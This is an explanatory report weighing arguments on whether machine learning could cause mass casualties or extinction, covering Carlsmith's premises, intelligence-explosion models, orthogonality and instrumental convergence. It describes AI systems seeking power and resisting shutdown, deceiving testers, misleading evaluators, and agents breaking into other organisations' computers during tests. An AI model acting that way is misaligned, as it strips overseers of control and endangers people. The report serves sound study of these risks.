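# Could machine learning cause large-scale harm to living things? The arguments for and against

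## What is being claimed, and which living things are meant?

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which software learns its behaviour from data or rewards instead of having it written out rule by rule. Chatbots, image generators and programs that predict the shapes of proteins all work this way. Some researchers argue that advanced systems of this kind could kill vast numbers of people, cause human extinction or damage life on Earth more widely. Others answer that this argument makes a remote possibility look probable. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because "catastrophe" can mean anything from a bad epidemic to the end of all life on Earth, and partly because machine learning systems differ from ordinary software in a way that matters to the dispute.

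### How a machine learning system gets its behaviour

Most current systems are built on a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes training as a sequence of stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. The network produces an output, such as a guess at the next word of a sentence, and an algorithm compares the guess with the real word and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This cycle repeats for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned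 a great deal but has not been specialised for a particular task. In post-training, developers may train the base model further on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, which scores its outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores can come from human raters or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer.

Engineers write the code that sets out a model's arithmetic and training procedure, but the same code can produce a helpful model or a dangerous one. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very long list of unlabelled numbers that nobody chose one by one. Bengio and colleagues describe the inner workings of models as still poorly understood. Developers therefore find out what a model does mostly by running it, and a test covers only the situations that the testers thought of.

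A small experiment from the same survey illustrates the difficulty. Researchers trained a game-playing system to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the system went past it to the old location. During training, "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had earned identical rewards, so the researchers could not have determined from the scores which of the two the network had learned.

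An AI agent is a machine learning system that takes actions over many steps, using tools, to complete a task. Developers make one by surrounding a model with "scaffolding", ordinary software that gives it a memory, a web browser and the use of a computer. A user states a goal in plain language, and the model drafts a plan, calls a tool, reads the result, revises the plan and repeats, with far less human supervision than a chatbot gets. Bengio and colleagues rate agents as riskier than chatbots because an agent's mistakes can affect the world directly, while a chatbot's usually have to pass through a person first.

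### Four levels of harm

*Mass casualties* means a million deaths or more. For example, somebody might release a new disease that kills several million people before vaccines are available. Hospitals fail in places and some governments may fall, but most people survive. Civilisation survived the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed an estimated 3 to 6 per cent of the world's population.

*Collapse of civilisation* is the loss of the large systems that keep billions of people fed, such as power grids, fertiliser plants, shipping, payments and government. For example, electricity might fail across several continents for years and famine soon follow, leaving the survivors to farm by hand.

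*Human extinction* means that no humans are left anywhere, including on remote islands, in Antarctic stations and in submarines that were at sea when the extinction began.

*Destruction of most life on Earth* includes species other than humans. This could happen if the atmosphere or climate changed so much that most plants could not grow, causing food chains to fail on land and at sea. Microbes deep in the rock might be unaffected.

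These outcomes differ so much in scale that evidence for one gives little support to the next. The threshold for mass casualties, a million deaths, is roughly one eight-thousandth of humanity, so an event a thousand times worse would still leave about seven in eight people alive. Evidence that an AI system can help a criminal grow a dangerous virus is therefore evidence about mass casualties. An argument for extinction would also have to explain why the virus would reach people who had isolated themselves, why nobody would be immune, or why something would go on pursuing the survivors. Because extinction would include a million deaths, it cannot be more probable than mass casualties, and it may be much less probable.

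The gap between human extinction and the end of all life is just as large. A germ that killed every human could leave oak trees and herring unharmed. Some wild species would probably do better without people, and the philosopher Greaves (2023) notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that a few writers think early human extinction would be good on balance for that reason. Anyone who claims that AI threatens life in general needs to identify a mechanism that acts on conditions nearly all organisms share, such as temperature, air or sunlight.

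Most of the literature is about people. Its central term, "existential risk", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Because the definition requires permanent harm, Bostrom classed a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, as "endurable". Either would be horrible and kill many people, but humanity could eventually recover.

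Greaves tests the idea against difficult cases. Humanity will die out eventually, if only when the universe can no longer support life, so extinction counts as a catastrophe only if it is premature. If *Homo sapiens* slowly evolved into another intelligent, feeling species, its disappearance would not be a disaster. Some outcomes also seem about as bad as extinction even though people survive them, such as a permanent fall to subsistence living or a world tyranny that nobody can ever remove. Greaves therefore proposes using premature extinction as the benchmark and counting any outcome that is nearly as bad. She concedes that this works only if premature extinction would be enormously bad, which some theories of population ethics do not clearly imply.

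In this report, *existential catastrophe* means human extinction or a permanent loss of comparable weight. The loss that comes up most often in arguments about AI is *disempowerment*, the permanent loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future, whether or not people die. For example, AI systems could run the economy, the armies and the courts while people live on, possibly in comfort, with almost no say over the next century. A forecast of "existential catastrophe from AI" is therefore not a forecast of how many people will die, although newspapers often report it as one.

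### Three sources of harm

The same death toll could come about in very different ways. In the simplest case, a person misuses the technology and the AI system does what its user wants. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, gives the extreme example of criminals who create and spread a disease that kills most of the world's population. People already attempt less extreme misuse. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed in September 2026 that it had blocked people who were trying to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. We can't tell from this disclosure how many others got through, or how far the blocked users would have got.

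A different problem is misalignment, where a system has goals or behaviour that its developers and users did not intend and would not want. Most examples are mundane. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but did not make the answers right more often. The severe version is called loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people either cannot regain it or can do so only at extreme cost. Experts disagree about whether loss of control could end in extinction, and some find loss of control itself implausible.

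Harm can also be unintended. Companies and governments might each gradually hand more decisions to AI systems because doing so is cheaper or faster, until people can no longer run things without them. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control. Other species could suffer if data centres and power stations spread over the land and water they need.

These categories can overlap. For example, a person might instruct an AI system to escape human control, out of malice or because they believe such systems should be free. That would begin as misuse and could end up looking like a takeover. The distinction still matters because the categories need different remedies. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps against misuse, but it doesn't address a system that misleads its own developers or a gradual handover that everyone involved has approved.

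### From Good to the autumn of 2026

The worry is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from humans, and within the decade the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that intelligent machines would pursue objectives of their own and that people would be unable to stop them. Irving John Good, who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, gave the argument its best-known form in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided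 it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That condition appears in the version that Bookmate, an e-book library, reproduces from a later book.

Later writers focused on that condition, but Good himself did not predict disaster. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine soon.

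In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that a system with harmless goals can still be harmful. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers take specific steps to prevent it. He used a chess-playing robot as his example. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) covered the subject at greater length.

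Until then this was mostly a discussion among philosophers and a small group of computer scientists. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. The preamble to the center's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that the text was kept short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might make it easier. Because the sentence gives no mechanism, date or probability, a signature is good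 evidence that the signatory took extinction seriously but almost no evidence about why.

The warnings of autumn 2026 were more specific. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduces his posts, in which he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives soften their language for the press. He put the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 per cent. His resignation is decent evidence that he is sincere, but it doesn't make his estimate right, and outsiders can't easily check his account of what colleagues say in private.

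Others backed him within days. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported that the Pentagon rejected the warning. Then on 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. Veiga reports that he warned that, without more work on safeguards, AI agents acting together could be capable of seizing the internet within six to twelve months. This claim is about computer networks, and although such a seizure would be a disaster, it would take a further step to cause mass casualties.

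Two open letters followed. In one, more than 100 experts asked for independent bodies to oversee the leading companies (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*). In the other, on 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a register of serious incidents (CNA, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*).

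At Thanksgiving, Nikola Jurkovic of METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems for dangers, published a letter to his family. He wrote that he was no longer sure they would see the next one, and advised them to store two weeks of food and water. *कोविड से भी भयावह हो सकता है 2027* (Kumar, 2026) lists Jurkovic's three fears: an AI system that escapes control and breaks into critical infrastructure, malicious people who make biological weapons with AI's help, and leaders who hand too much authority to machines.

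### Who holds which view

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, takes the most alarmed position and wants nobody to build AI far smarter than humans with present methods. Its researcher Aaron Scher told TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster, in November 2026 that "we don't know how to do that safely" and that the attempt would go catastrophically wrong. Hinton and Bengio also consider extinction a real possibility and support oversight; Bengio wants development of the most advanced systems to slow down. Outsiders find the position of Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI the oddest, because both signed the 2023 statement and both run companies that build the technology.

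Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but disagrees with them about almost all of this. He considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown and blames the recent security incidents mainly on bad engineering. Other critics object more to the attention the forecast gets than to the forecast itself. They say talk of doomsday distracts from existing harms and may produce rules that favour large companies over small ones. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety specialist at OpenAI, complains in Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* that people often discuss human extinction without quantifiable evidence.

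Governments' positions do not exactly match any of them. President Trump has played down the need for his administration to check AI development, but accepts that some regulation is necessary. Xi Jinping warned in July 2026 that AI must not evade human control. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, thinks the bloc's existing AI Act is enough to deal with rogue systems.

The experts disagree more about extinction than about lesser disasters. Khlaaf, despite her doubts, warns that using AI to operate nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor expects AI to give attackers a temporary advantage over defenders in computer security. LeCun and Bengio, who disagree about AI takeover, both fear what would happen if control of AI ended up in very few hands.

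## What are the steps from advanced AI to catastrophe?

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks the argument for this risk into six premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can identify the premise they doubt. Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. He multiplied these probabilities to estimate the chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070.

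The premises concern what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Such a system would outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It would make plans and carry them out. Its model of the world would be accurate enough to predict what it could achieve by gaining power over people.

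| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
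| Power-seeking: some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The argument that advanced AI is possible starts from the brain's physical limits. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and the brain has to fit inside a skull, while a computer can fill a warehouse. Carlsmith's 65 per cent came from his own forecast of AI progress, which he did not defend in the report. The incentive to build such systems is that many valuable jobs seem to need planning and a grasp of consequences. He left a 20 per cent chance for doubt because collections of narrow tools might do the same work. That reservation looks weaker now that companies sell AI agents that plan over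 many steps.

Carlsmith found it hard to judge how difficult alignment would be. The premise is that safe APS systems would be much harder to build than tempting, unsafe ones, not that they would be impossible. The best reason to believe it is that developers neither choose nor fully understand the objectives of the network that training produces. But they can train against any power-seeking they observe, and ordinary testing should expose many problems unless the system actively deceives its testers. Carlsmith was unsure how common such deception would be.

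If unsafe systems are easier to build and tempting to use, somebody will probably use them. Companies and governments differ in how careful they are, and the careless ones put pressure on the rest. The systems would then have a reason to seek power because resources and protection from shutdown help with almost any goal, a thesis called instrumental convergence. Carlsmith gave a 35 per cent chance that this power-seeking would never cause a trillion dollars of damage (about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina), partly because he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings.

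Even a trillion dollars of damage would fall far short of ending human control. After a serious accident, governments might pass new laws, recall products or ban some systems, much as nuclear accidents helped turn the United States away from nuclear power. But these corrections take time, and Carlsmith thought they could fail if AI systems were automating AI development and capabilities were rising very quickly.

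The final premise would be false if any sufficiently intelligent machine came to pursue good goals, but Carlsmith doubts that it would. A program built to lose at chess would not start trying to win because it became more intelligent. Carlsmith's 95 per cent for this premise concerns the value of the future, so the 5 per cent at the bottom of the table is not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

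Rohin Shah, who reviewed the report for the Alignment Newsletter, chose his own probabilities for the premises before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 per cent, which he then adjusted to about 4. The agreement between their estimates is less impressive than it looks, because modest changes to the probabilities of several premises can greatly change their product.

Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent by May 2022, and he explained why in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). His earlier estimates of a 65 per cent chance of APS systems and a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe implied that, once such systems existed, humanity would have about a 92 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. But when he imagined facing a machine that outstripped people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more than 8 per cent scared. He considered the objection that this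 fear might be like a flying phobia, which gets worse on the plane even though the plane is no less safe, but he trusted his future self, who would have more evidence. This is a reasonable way to find an inconsistency in one's own beliefs, but it can't show which belief is wrong, so his revision gives other people much less reason to change their minds than a new discovery about AI would.

### Why some expect everyone to die

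The same newsletter summarises a reply to Carlsmith from Nate Soares of MIRI, who expected advanced systems to arrive significantly sooner. Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, later made a much more pessimistic argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that if anyone builds an AI system far beyond human ability, using anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

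The first step is training. Yudkowsky and Soares think it will eventually favour systems that pursue goals, because a system that keeps looking for ways round obstacles completes more tasks. But as in the coin-collecting experiment, the scores don't determine which goals a system learns, and the range of possible goals could be much wider for a far more capable system.

Yudkowsky and Soares mainly compare training an AI to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and a taste for sugar helped our ancestors do that. Modern humans later invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Someone who knew only what natural selection rewarded could not have predicted either invention, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the goals of a trained superintelligence to surprise its makers in the same way.

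They treat death as the default because they think very few of those possible goals would be best served by a world full of healthy, free people. Humans occupy land and use energy that the system could put to other uses, and they might try to shut it down or build a rival. The system could kill them without hating them. The book compares the resulting conflict to a game against a top chess program, in which a spectator can predict the winner but not the moves. Developers also wouldn't get a second attempt. They can safely test a system only while it is too weak to defeat them, but their methods have to work once it is strong enough.

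This amounts to treating alignment difficulty and disempowerment as nearly certain, whereas Carlsmith gave each a probability of 40 per cent. El Louadi (2025) complains in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the book presents Good and Bostrom's old argument as a certainty. The complaint is partly fair. If nobody can predict what goals training will produce, confidence that everyone will die requires a further claim, that nearly all the likely goals are lethal. The book supports this claim mostly with analogies, and the evolutionary one is imperfect because nobody was steering human evolution, whereas developers choose the training data, examine the results and train again. Carlsmith makes a similar point about humans and chimpanzees, but adds that whether people will have good enough control over AI training is a separate question.

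### How an intelligence explosion would work

Neither argument requires AI progress to speed up suddenly, but both become more worrying if it does, because people would have less time to notice and correct failures. Good's intelligence explosion would be such a speed-up, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) presents a current version of the idea. Its 22 authors include Hinton and Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

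Arguments that AI could speed up its own development focus on software, because new chips and factories take years to build, while a company can put an improved model to work on the next one almost immediately. As AI systems take over more research tasks, they add to the research workforce, which then produces better systems that can take over still more tasks.

A single company could run enough AI systems to match millions of human researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, within an estimated range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that AI systems as good as expert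 researchers will exist and will cost no more to run than today's models.

A huge workforce could still make slow progress if good ideas became harder to find. The authors use a standard model from the economics of innovation to weigh the two effects:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to extra effort, and β measures how much harder progress gets as the software improves. After full automation, E rises in proportion to A, so the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). This growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller.

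Economists express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. An explosion requires r to be above 1. Central estimates for three areas of AI research, from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, range from 1.2 to 1.9. With the average values of λ (1.40) and β (1.01) across the three areas, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, nine take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times faster, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

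Two of the three 90 per cent ranges for r in that calculation extend below 1, where there would be no explosion. The historical data come from years in which computing power was also growing quickly, so some gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. Other errors, such as leaving out improvements made after a model's main training run, could bias r in the opposite direction. The 17 months also start from full automation, which no company has reached.

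Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's count, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. In 2023 the best systems could complete only research tasks that take experts seconds, but they can now complete tasks that take hours or days. If the trend since 2024 continues, by mid-2028 they will be able to complete projects that take experts several months.

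These measurements are good evidence that automation is advancing rapidly, but weaker evidence that AI progress itself is about to accelerate. Companies produced the figures about their own work, and code is only one part of research. If a quarter of the time in a research project goes on steps that AI can't speed up, the project can go at most four times faster, even if everything else becomes instantaneous. For a tenfold speed-up, those steps could take no more than a tenth of the original time. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete, and that models that do well on benchmarks don't always make real work faster.

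They do not claim that an intelligence explosion has begun or estimate the probability that one will. They think productivity gains have not reached the necessary threshold, although newer systems are probably getting close. They also accept that AI could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it does so generally, which would give society more time. They mention extinction only as the most extreme outcome that loss of control might lead to. They conclude that an explosion is plausible enough for governments to prepare for one now, and the evidence supports that.

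### Reasons it might not happen

AI researchers already face bottlenecks. They need computing power to test their ideas, and a major training run can take three months or more. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data available suggest that software improvements alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues consider this unsettled, because researchers can already learn something about large models from small ones. They have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. Toby Ord examines the delay between rounds of research in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

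Luuk (2026) develops the bottleneck objection mathematically in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. In his model, intelligence helps a researcher choose which hypothesis to test but does not make the test faster. A perfect chooser always picks the best available hypothesis, while an ordinary one does so a tenth of the time and otherwise picks at random. The perfect chooser can therefore progress at most ten times faster, however hard the problem is. In Luuk's simulations, the perfect chooser finished in about 9 units of time when tests were quick and about 900 when each test took a hundred times as long.

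Luuk, who works in research at Pfizer, has identified a real constraint on biology and engineering. The constraint applies less well to an explosion in software, and he acknowledges that purely digital work weakens it. His model also assumes that greater intelligence never leads to quicker tests, though a clever experimenter would look for them. His result is therefore a better argument against a machine inventing new physical technologies in a weekend than against AI research getting much faster.

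Other critics think humans can't be removed from the self-improvement loop so easily. El Louadi argued in November 2025 that people still define what AI systems search for, the range of possible solutions and the measure of success. He found no case of sustained, autonomous self-improvement in sixty years. As far as the public evidence goes, the full process that Good described still hasn't happened, but the 2026 figures show AI taking over work that human researchers used to do. The lack of past cases is a weaker argument when the supposed ingredients of that process are increasing.

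One of El Louadi's statistics is also weak evidence that AI research is becoming less productive. He points out that spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year while annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit, even if research is as productive as before.

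The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman makes a better version of the objection in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He accepts that AI systems can improve parts of their own machinery. AlphaEvolve, for example, has proposed changes to algorithms used in training the language model it runs on. But he doubts that such improvements add up to a self-sustaining process. He compares the problem with efforts to create life in the laboratory, where chemists have made many of the components of a cell but cannot get them to work together as one. He also asks what score an AI system could have been maximising that would have led it to invent calculus or quantum mechanics.

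Whether that matters depends on how much progress is possible without a conceptual revolution. The estimates of r are based on the ordinary progress of recent years, much of which came from better training methods and more efficient algorithms. AI systems might speed up this progress enormously, then run out of improvements they can find by testing and adjusting. Klainerman's argument gives a reason to expect such a stopping point, but we can't infer from it whether AI would become dangerous before reaching that point.

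The philosopher David Thorstad makes a systematic case that growth would run out early. His *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving machines would keep accelerating until they were far more intelligent than any human. He argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence and that growth of this kind rarely lasts. Good ideas become harder to find. For example, keeping computer chips improving at their usual rate took about eighteen times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. The slowest part of a process also eventually limits the whole, and hardware runs into physical limits. Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly steady improvement at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting. He finds the arguments that Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers gave for an intelligence explosion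 too weak to overcome these doubts.

The calculation already includes some of this, because r accounts for ideas getting harder to find. The chess evidence is hard to interpret, since each fixed gain in a player's rating multiplies their odds of winning. Thorstad's argument is stronger about the long run. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1, and they don't know how far AI could progress before it did. The practical disagreement is therefore about how long the acceleration lasts. If progress became ten times faster and then stopped accelerating, there would be no singularity in Thorstad's sense, but governments would still have only about five weeks to deal with each year's worth of progress at today's pace.

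### Does capability bring power?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor are less interested in whether AI research speeds up. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI affects the world mainly when people put it to use, and that this takes decades. They compare AI to electricity: for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric generators did little for productivity, because factories had to change their layout, their training and the way they organised work.

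"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Its evidence includes a review of about 50 systems that predict people's behaviour for purposes such as criminal justice and insurance, most of which used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. A tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why institutions are cautious. It seemed accurate when its developer tested it, but it missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of the signs it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. Self-driving cars have taken more than twenty years to develop because each round of learning has to be safe enough for public roads, whereas a game-playing program can learn by playing itself for a few hours.

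Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the concern should be power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have tools and accumulated knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Engineers can give a system access only to what it needs for its task, monitor its actions and install automatic cut-offs. They expect the market to encourage such controls, since a badly controlled system makes too many costly mistakes, and they want regulation where market incentives fall short.

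Luuk's simulations give this some support. When ten steps in a digital task required outside authorisation, the advantage of a superintelligent searcher over an ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. But this result holds only if the system cannot bypass the authorisation, and a system good at hacking or persuading officials might be able to. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting political events. Both predictions are specific enough to be proved wrong, so they are a useful test of the whole view. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, although an army might deliberately hand power to a machine.

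The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), in which AI systems automate AI research and quickly become superhuman. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), disputes the claim that institutions will slow the adoption of AI, noting that doctors and lawyers had started using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions' approval. The group also rejects firm limits on how fast AI research can go, and it doubts that people could keep control of much more capable systems without first solving the alignment problem.

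The reply is strongest on where AI spreads first. AI companies don't need hospitals or factories to change before they use AI for their own research. That work is mostly digital, its success is often easy to measure, and Chan and colleagues expect it to be among the first kinds of work AI automates. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI development will be automated gradually and that faster research would not by itself speed up AI's effects on society. They may be right about benefits such as new medicines, but their argument is less reassuring about loss of control, because a system could cause trouble from inside the company that made it. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test.

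The two groups later found that they agreed about more than their titles suggest. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accepted that AI would behave like a normal technology until it became broadly capable of replacing human thought, that such a system would not be normal if it arrived in the near future, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. They still disagree mostly about timing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 forecast from the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". If that forecast is correct, the first signs would appear in the pace of research at a few companies, while statistics on AI use in the wider economy might still look ordinary.

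## Would a capable system seek power over people?

A system could be brilliant at science and strategy without trying to control anyone. Two of Carlsmith's premises, that alignment is difficult and that some deployed systems will seek power, therefore depend on what goals AI systems will have. In this debate, a system has a goal if its plans reliably steer towards some outcome. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) point out that these arguments don't require machines to be conscious or to have humanlike desires.

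Some people doubt that advanced AI needs goals even in this thin sense. The engineer Eric Drexler argues that developers can and should build it without them. Carlsmith thinks goals could emerge in training even if nobody intended them to, because they help a system do complicated jobs.

### Can a very intelligent system have a terrible goal?

Bostrom thinks a capable system would seek power over people. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which is a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, illustrates the thesis with a machine that is as intelligent as you like and wants only to make paperclips or dance the Macarena. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding the means to an end, and that skill doesn't determine the end. The thesis is about what is possible,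 so it gives no reason by itself to think that bad goals are likely.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the thesis for this narrow kind of intelligence. But they think a machine would threaten humanity only if it had a richer kind, which includes the ability to reflect on its own goals and change them. In their view, such a machine would seek rational and ethical coherence, so it might not keep its original goal. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without revising their goals in this way. These cases show that general intelligence doesn't guarantee decent goals, but not how often generally intelligent machines would lack them.

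### Useful, worth pursuing, worth a catastrophe

Even if we can't predict a system's final goal, we might predict some of its plans. In his version of instrumental convergence, Bostrom claims both that some things are useful for a wide range of goals and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He lists surviving, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, and gaining better technology and more resources. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or to pay for computers that search for proofs.

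Some items on the list have less support than others. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI system might avoid improving itself because it might be unable to control its successor's goals. Hardly anything on the list is useful for some goals, such as doing nothing.

Thorstad (2026) explains in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that Bostrom's thesis conflates claims that need different amounts of evidence. The weakest claim is that power would help with many goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue it. An argument for existential catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that these agents would be likely to seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

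Thorstad gives the example of robbing a bank. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He does seek some money, such as his monthly pay. But very few people go as far as robbery, and almost nobody seeks permanent control over humanity, which most people wouldn't enjoy anyway. So even a proof that AI systems would find power useful and seek some of it wouldn't explain why they would accept the ruin of humanity to get it.

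An agent may want something and not pursue it, for reasons other than scruples. Gallow notes that being a billionaire would help him, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values his time more than the money and would probably fail. People sometimes answer that such projects would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligent system. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks would be small is already assuming something about the system's desires.

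The bank example is convincing about people because most of them have scruples, but it doesn't show that AI systems will. A system with a single goal would have no other concerns to weigh against that goal. Thorstad also asks for more than Carlsmith's argument needs. Carlsmith's premise is that some deployed systems will seek power in harmful ways, whereas Thorstad wants evidence that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek it to a catastrophic degree. A few dangerous systems among thousands could be enough to cause a catastrophe, though they would have to overcome the other systems as well as the humans.

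### How training can produce the wrong goal

Reward misspecification means that developers accidentally reward behaviour they don't want. In one case Bales and colleagues describe, researchers trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for scoring points, which seemed a reasonable stand-in for winning. The system learned to steer in circles and collect points over and over without winning the race.

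Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is right. A system learns a goal that works well in training and then pursues it in situations where it no longer makes sense. For example, researchers trained a system to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. Shields protected it from the monsters, so it learned to collect them. When the researchers moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields, although it no longer needed them. The coin-collecting system that ran past its coin had the same problem.

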